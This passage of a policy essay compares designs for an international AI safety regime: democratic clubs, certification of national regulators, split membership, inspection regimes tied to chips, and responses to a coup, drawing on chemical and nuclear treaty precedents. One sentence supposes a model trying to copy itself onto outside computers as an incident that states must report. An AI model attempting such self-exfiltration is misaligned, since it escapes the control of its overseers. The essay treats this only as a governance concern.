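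The treaty would therefore bind every state but let only some control it. Brazil and Germany, for example, would have to obey limits even though either the United States or China could block their attempts to change them. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the council's legitimacy would depend on the continuing consent of democracies such as Brazil and Germany.

The draft would also give governments new powers to track chips and watch researchers, which an autocrat could misuse. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think a race would be worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of ten people or fewer. Their argument depends on their forecast, so someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, or easier to control, has less reason to accept the surveillance.

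### Inspection, consensus and the value of a lead

Chatham House, a British foreign policy think tank, doubts that either power would sign an enforceable agreement under present conditions. It argues that China cannot let outsiders see confidential models and training methods, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. The Institute's draft would require this kind of access, with developers showing inspectors all their training code and data for larger runs and providing copies of the model on request. The incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 requires no comparable access.

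Inspection is also harder in a closed society. An engineer who knows about a secret data centre in China cannot safely tell a journalist. Yet the Soviet Union admitted American inspectors to its missile sites under a 1987 treaty, while the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets. Whether a state is democratic therefore does not reliably predict whether it will accept inspectors.

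Ryan concludes from the 2001 failure that governments should start designing inspection methods early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists some verification methods among the work that competitors can share to their mutual benefit. Sharing that work would be a modest start, because a developer can copy a trained model in secret, which makes models harder to verify than the missiles that inspectors could count in the 1980s.

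Another objection is that wide membership produces weak rules. Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus could reduce AI agreements to the lowest common denominator, which is the 9.6% case in the example. But the strength of the rules also depends on how members vote. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds majority that binds everyone, so a reluctant government cannot block them alone. A club of democracies that worked by consensus could produce rules just as weak, as the Community of Democracies found.

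The last objection is that a universal regime would give up the advantage democracies now have. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead to buy time for managing risks and to strengthen the US position in negotiations, while keeping international cooperation possible. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

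A state's lead can give it room to slow down without making its rival slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the leader pauses, the follower keeps racing until it catches up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes conditions in which two states race even though both expect the race to end in ruin, because each fears the other's victory more. Denying chips to China could strengthen that fear if Beijing came to believe it was about to lose permanently. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which borrows the vocabulary of Chinese diplomacy, already portrays export controls as placing national interests above the common good. Chips are a useful bargaining tool only if China believes it can regain access to them by accepting limits.

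### Which states are capable

The argument for including China does not automatically apply to all 193 UN members. To prevent a loss of control, a regime needs the states where developers could train a frontier system and those that supply the hardware. It needs the suppliers because the supply chain is global, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that verification will probably require cooperation across it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. The Institute's draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Most of the other suppliers are democracies, but the United Arab Emirates, which is building some of the largest data centres, is not.

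If AI research continues, more states will become capable of building dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, too few to need approval under the draft treaty. The draft therefore restricts research as well as computing. Without such limits, a regime that began with only the leading states would have to keep admitting newly capable states or find a way to stop them from building dangerous AI. If it admitted only democracies, it could not admit a newly capable autocracy, however carefully that state's developers behaved.

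## Designs between a democratic club and a universal body

A club of democracies would leave out some of the states that could cause an AI catastrophe. A body open to all states would include them, but its rules might be weak, and dictators would share its benefits. Founders could try to avoid both problems in at least four ways. They could admit any state that meets safety standards, reserve only some benefits for democracies, start with democracies and admit others later, or start with the most capable states whatever their form of government.

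### Certifying how states regulate AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out how a conduct condition could apply to whole countries. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify the states that meet them, whether or not they hold elections. Similarly, in aviation, the United States checks whether a foreign country's regulator meets international standards and can bar that country's airlines if the regulator does not.

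To earn a certificate, a state would have to pass the standards into law and show that it can enforce them. In one version of the plan, its regulator would license three things:

- models that take more than 10²⁴ calculations to train
- companies that train models above a set size
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies

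National regulators would inspect their own companies, so China would not have to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors. A state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies.

Certified states would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. They might also have to write these bans into their own laws to keep their certificates. Punishing a violator usually takes political will, but this rule would make punishment the default, so a government would need political will to avoid it.

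The threat works only if certified states buy enough. Suppose a country's AI companies earn 100 a year abroad, and meeting the standards costs the country 20. If 45 of that 100 comes from certified states, the country gains by complying. If the largest of them, which buys 30, then leaves the system, the rest buy only 15, and the country has reason to give up its certificate too. Trager and colleagues accept that losing a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

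An autocrat could meet these standards without risking an election, which makes this the easiest of the four designs for China to join on equal terms. There is also some evidence that certification changes laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, found 36% of countries complying with its recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues add that money laundering itself is hard to measure, so certification may have changed laws more than it reduced the crime.

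The same weakness would be worse in AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades states' AI rules, uses public searches to judge how well each state can enforce its rules across borders. A search can find a published agreement between two regulators, but it cannot show whether one of them ignores violations by a favoured company. A certifying body would need much better evidence, yet it would depend on national regulators for most of it. The plan also leaves out military AI, so a government could move its most dangerous project into the military.

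Members might also use certificates in unrelated disputes. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine rather than its record on money laundering.

### Different members for different functions

Founders could instead split the work between two groups. Every state would report AI incidents and obey basic safety limits, and democracies would also share chips, advanced models and military help among themselves. Trager and colleagues consider a similar split, with one set of standards for the whole world and stricter ones among aligned states.

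Under this design, China would have to warn every other government, including the American one, if a Chinese model tried to copy itself onto outside computers, but it would not receive American military AI in return. Democracies could also ban AI-powered repression within their own group. Membership would therefore fit each problem better than it could with a single list of members.

The universal group would have little to offer. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. If democracies kept all the advanced chips, China would accept limits on its companies and get only warnings about accidents in return. The limits would also have to bind the democracies' joint military projects, or outsiders would see the limits as a way to preserve the democracies' lead.

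Democracies could reserve military help for themselves and sell chips to any state that admits inspectors. But chips used to train a model for hospitals can also be used to train one for drones, so it would be hard to limit military help to democracies. Incident reports can also reveal weaknesses that a rival's army could use, so a government that felt threatened by the democratic group would probably report less.

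### Starting with democracies and admitting others later

Amodei's coalition would grow this way, and he hopes that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join". A small group can agree quickly. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think even "just a few major players" could begin a certification system and use trade to draw in the rest. Their longer report adds that the option of a small group might make a wider agreement easier, presumably because reluctant states would know others could go ahead without them.

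An outsider has to reform before it knows whether the founders will keep their promise to admit it, so the voting rule for admission can affect whether reform is worthwhile. Suppose a government values joining at 100, puts the burden of reform at 50, and has no chance of admission without reform. Each of ten founders is independently 90% likely to approve a reformed applicant. If all ten must approve, the chance of admission is 35%, and the expected benefit of 35 is less than the burden of reform. If eight votes are enough, the chance rises to 93%, which makes reform worthwhile.

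Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization shows how long consensus can take. Russia applied in 1993 and joined in 2012. Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia in 2008, withheld its agreement until late 2011. If an AI coalition took 19 years to admit a member, the world would be very different by the time that member joined.

Founders could make their promise more believable by publishing the entry tests at the start, letting an outside panel judge whether an applicant has met them, and setting a deadline for the vote. They could also deliver benefits in stages, with a first shipment of chips when inspectors arrive and more after a year of compliance. Above all, they would have to say whether later members must hold free elections. If so, China's ruling party would probably lose more by joining than it could gain from any reward the coalition could offer.

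A separate problem is that latecomers usually have to accept the founders' rules. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear powers, and each can veto amendments. An AI coalition could promise to renegotiate its rules after five years, or once it had admitted a certain number of new members. But founders who expect autocracies to join would worry that the newcomers might weaken the rules. They could require a larger majority to change safety limits than to decide anything else, which would let newcomers influence the budget or the choice of inspectors without endangering the limits.

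The most likely cause of failure in this design is that the founders stop wanting new members. Each new member with access to chips would reduce their lead, and they could always find another condition that an applicant had not met. Meanwhile, excluded states could develop their own chips and put their efforts into China's organisation.

### Starting with the most capable states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty takes the opposite approach, giving the United States and China the first seats on its executive council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says the council will probably add states with "specific leverage over AI development", but argues for keeping it small so that it can change the rules quickly. The paper also proposes building up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and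 confidence-building measures.

Washington and Beijing made a modest start on AI cooperation in 2026. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that in September they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen to establish minimum guardrails, and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Nine days after that meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how their understanding on military decisions would work. So far the two governments have agreed on very little that anyone could inspect.

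A regime with two members is attractive mainly because it could cover most of the developers closest to the frontier. But it would depend entirely on relations between those members, and a crisis over Taiwan could end it abruptly.

If the core survived, it might never admit more states. The UN Security Council has had the same five permanent seats since 1945, because any change needs the consent of the states that hold them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a more flexible rule. Its outgoing board gives seats on the next board to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. But a seat based on capability rewards a government for building the systems the regime is trying to restrain. Reserving other seats for chip suppliers and for countries with weak defences against cyberattacks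 or pandemics would reduce that incentive.

### A coup in a country with frontier AI

Suppose the army seizes power in a democracy that has a frontier AI company and belongs to an AI safety body. Foreign inspectors are working in the company's data centres. The generals say they will honour the country's treaties, and they want to keep its vote in the body and its supply of chips.

| Design | What the coup changes | What happens to inspections |
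|---|---|---|
| Democracy-only club that expels | The state loses its membership | The duty to admit inspectors ends |
| Democracy-only club that suspends | The state loses its vote and benefits | The duty continues, but the generals gain less by honouring it |
| Certification | Nothing, while the regulator keeps enforcing the standards | They continue |
| Division by function | The state loses the benefits reserved for democracies | The duty continues under the universal rules |
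| Democratic core that widens | The state no longer meets the test for founders | They could continue on the terms offered to later members |
| Core of capable states | Nothing | They continue, and the generals may hold a veto |

Members who want to uphold the democratic rule have to consider how the generals might respond. In the illustrative example of ten developers, a developer has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year under inspection and a 2% chance without it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the generals will end inspections if they keep all their rights, and a 40% chance if the body suspends them. The expected risk is then 0.38% a year without suspension and 0.92% with it. If expulsion were certain to end inspections, the risk would be 2% a year.

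Suspension could still be the better choice. It might discourage officers in other member states from attempting a coup, and it would keep dangerous test results away from a government that could use them against its own people. The members could get part of this benefit with fewer drawbacks by suspending only some rights. They could take away the generals' vote and their access to detailed reports on how to break into foreign networks, but everyone is safer if the generals can still report an accident and get technical help to contain it.

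If members cut off all chip supplies and impose sanctions on the day of the coup, they have no further penalties to threaten when the generals consider expelling the inspectors. They could instead take away the country's vote and stop sales of the newest chips at once, and keep the heaviest penalties in case the generals end inspections.

If the coup took place in the country that designs most of the chips, the generals could retaliate against any penalty by cutting off the other members' supply.

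### Removing rights and keeping duties

The Chemical Weapons Convention already separates a member's rights from its duties. Under Article XII, members can suspend the rights of a state that ignores a request to correct a violation, until it acts "to conform with its obligations". Members first used this power in 2021, against Syria (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021). Syria had missed a 90-day deadline to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in 2017. The decision (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021) took away its rights to vote, stand for election to the executive council and hold office. The suspension was "without prejudice" to Syria's obligations, so Syria still had to admit inspectors and destroy its weapons.

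Syria did not become more cooperative after its suspension. According to a United Nations briefing, from that April it refused a visa to one member of the team checking its declarations, which prevented a new round of talks in Damascus. But it had obstructed investigators before the suspension too, so the penalty may have made little difference. Reuters (2026) describes the loss of rights as largely symbolic.

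The continuing duties became valuable when rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that under its new government Syria remained the same party to the treaty, with the same obligations. Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, and in June 2026 Syria declared weapons and facilities that Assad had hidden. Members restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, although the 2021 decision had required it to complete every step first and 19 of the 26 questions about its weapons programme were still open. The new rulers had taken power by force, but members judged them on their cooperation with inspectors.

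The IAEA's statute similarly allows two thirds of voting members to suspend a persistent violator. Suspension does not end inspections, because they rest mainly on separate agreements with each state. When North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, its inspection agreement remained legally in force because it was tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some inspectors stayed at its main nuclear site under a deal with the United States.

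That deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the United States and its partners stopped the fuel shipments they had promised. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it needed to give only one day because it had served the rest during an earlier attempt to leave in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The sequence shows how quickly inspections can end once a government loses the benefits that came with them, although the loss of fuel was not the only cause, since North Korea was probably already cheating.

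A state can also stop inspections without leaving. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed while it faced threats of military attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also reaffirmed its commitment to resume its obligations when conditions allowed. That gives inspectors a legal basis for returning, but for now they cannot check what Iran is doing. If members of an AI body threatened to bomb a junta's data centres, they might lose the ability to inspect them in the same way.

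An AI treaty could reduce these risks by tying inspections to chips instead of membership. A state that bought chips as a member would have to accept inspections for as long as it kept them, even after leaving the treaty. The IAEA's statute offers a model, because it lets the board demand the return of equipment that a violator received through the agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a non-proliferation treaty covering the most advanced chips.

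Enforcing that duty against a hostile government would still be difficult. Engineers could design chips that stop working unless they receive regular authorisation from abroad, but Scher and colleagues warn that remote checks are at an early stage and that owners might avoid them by refusing software updates. Until such controls are reliable, inspectors will need the government's permission to enter the building.
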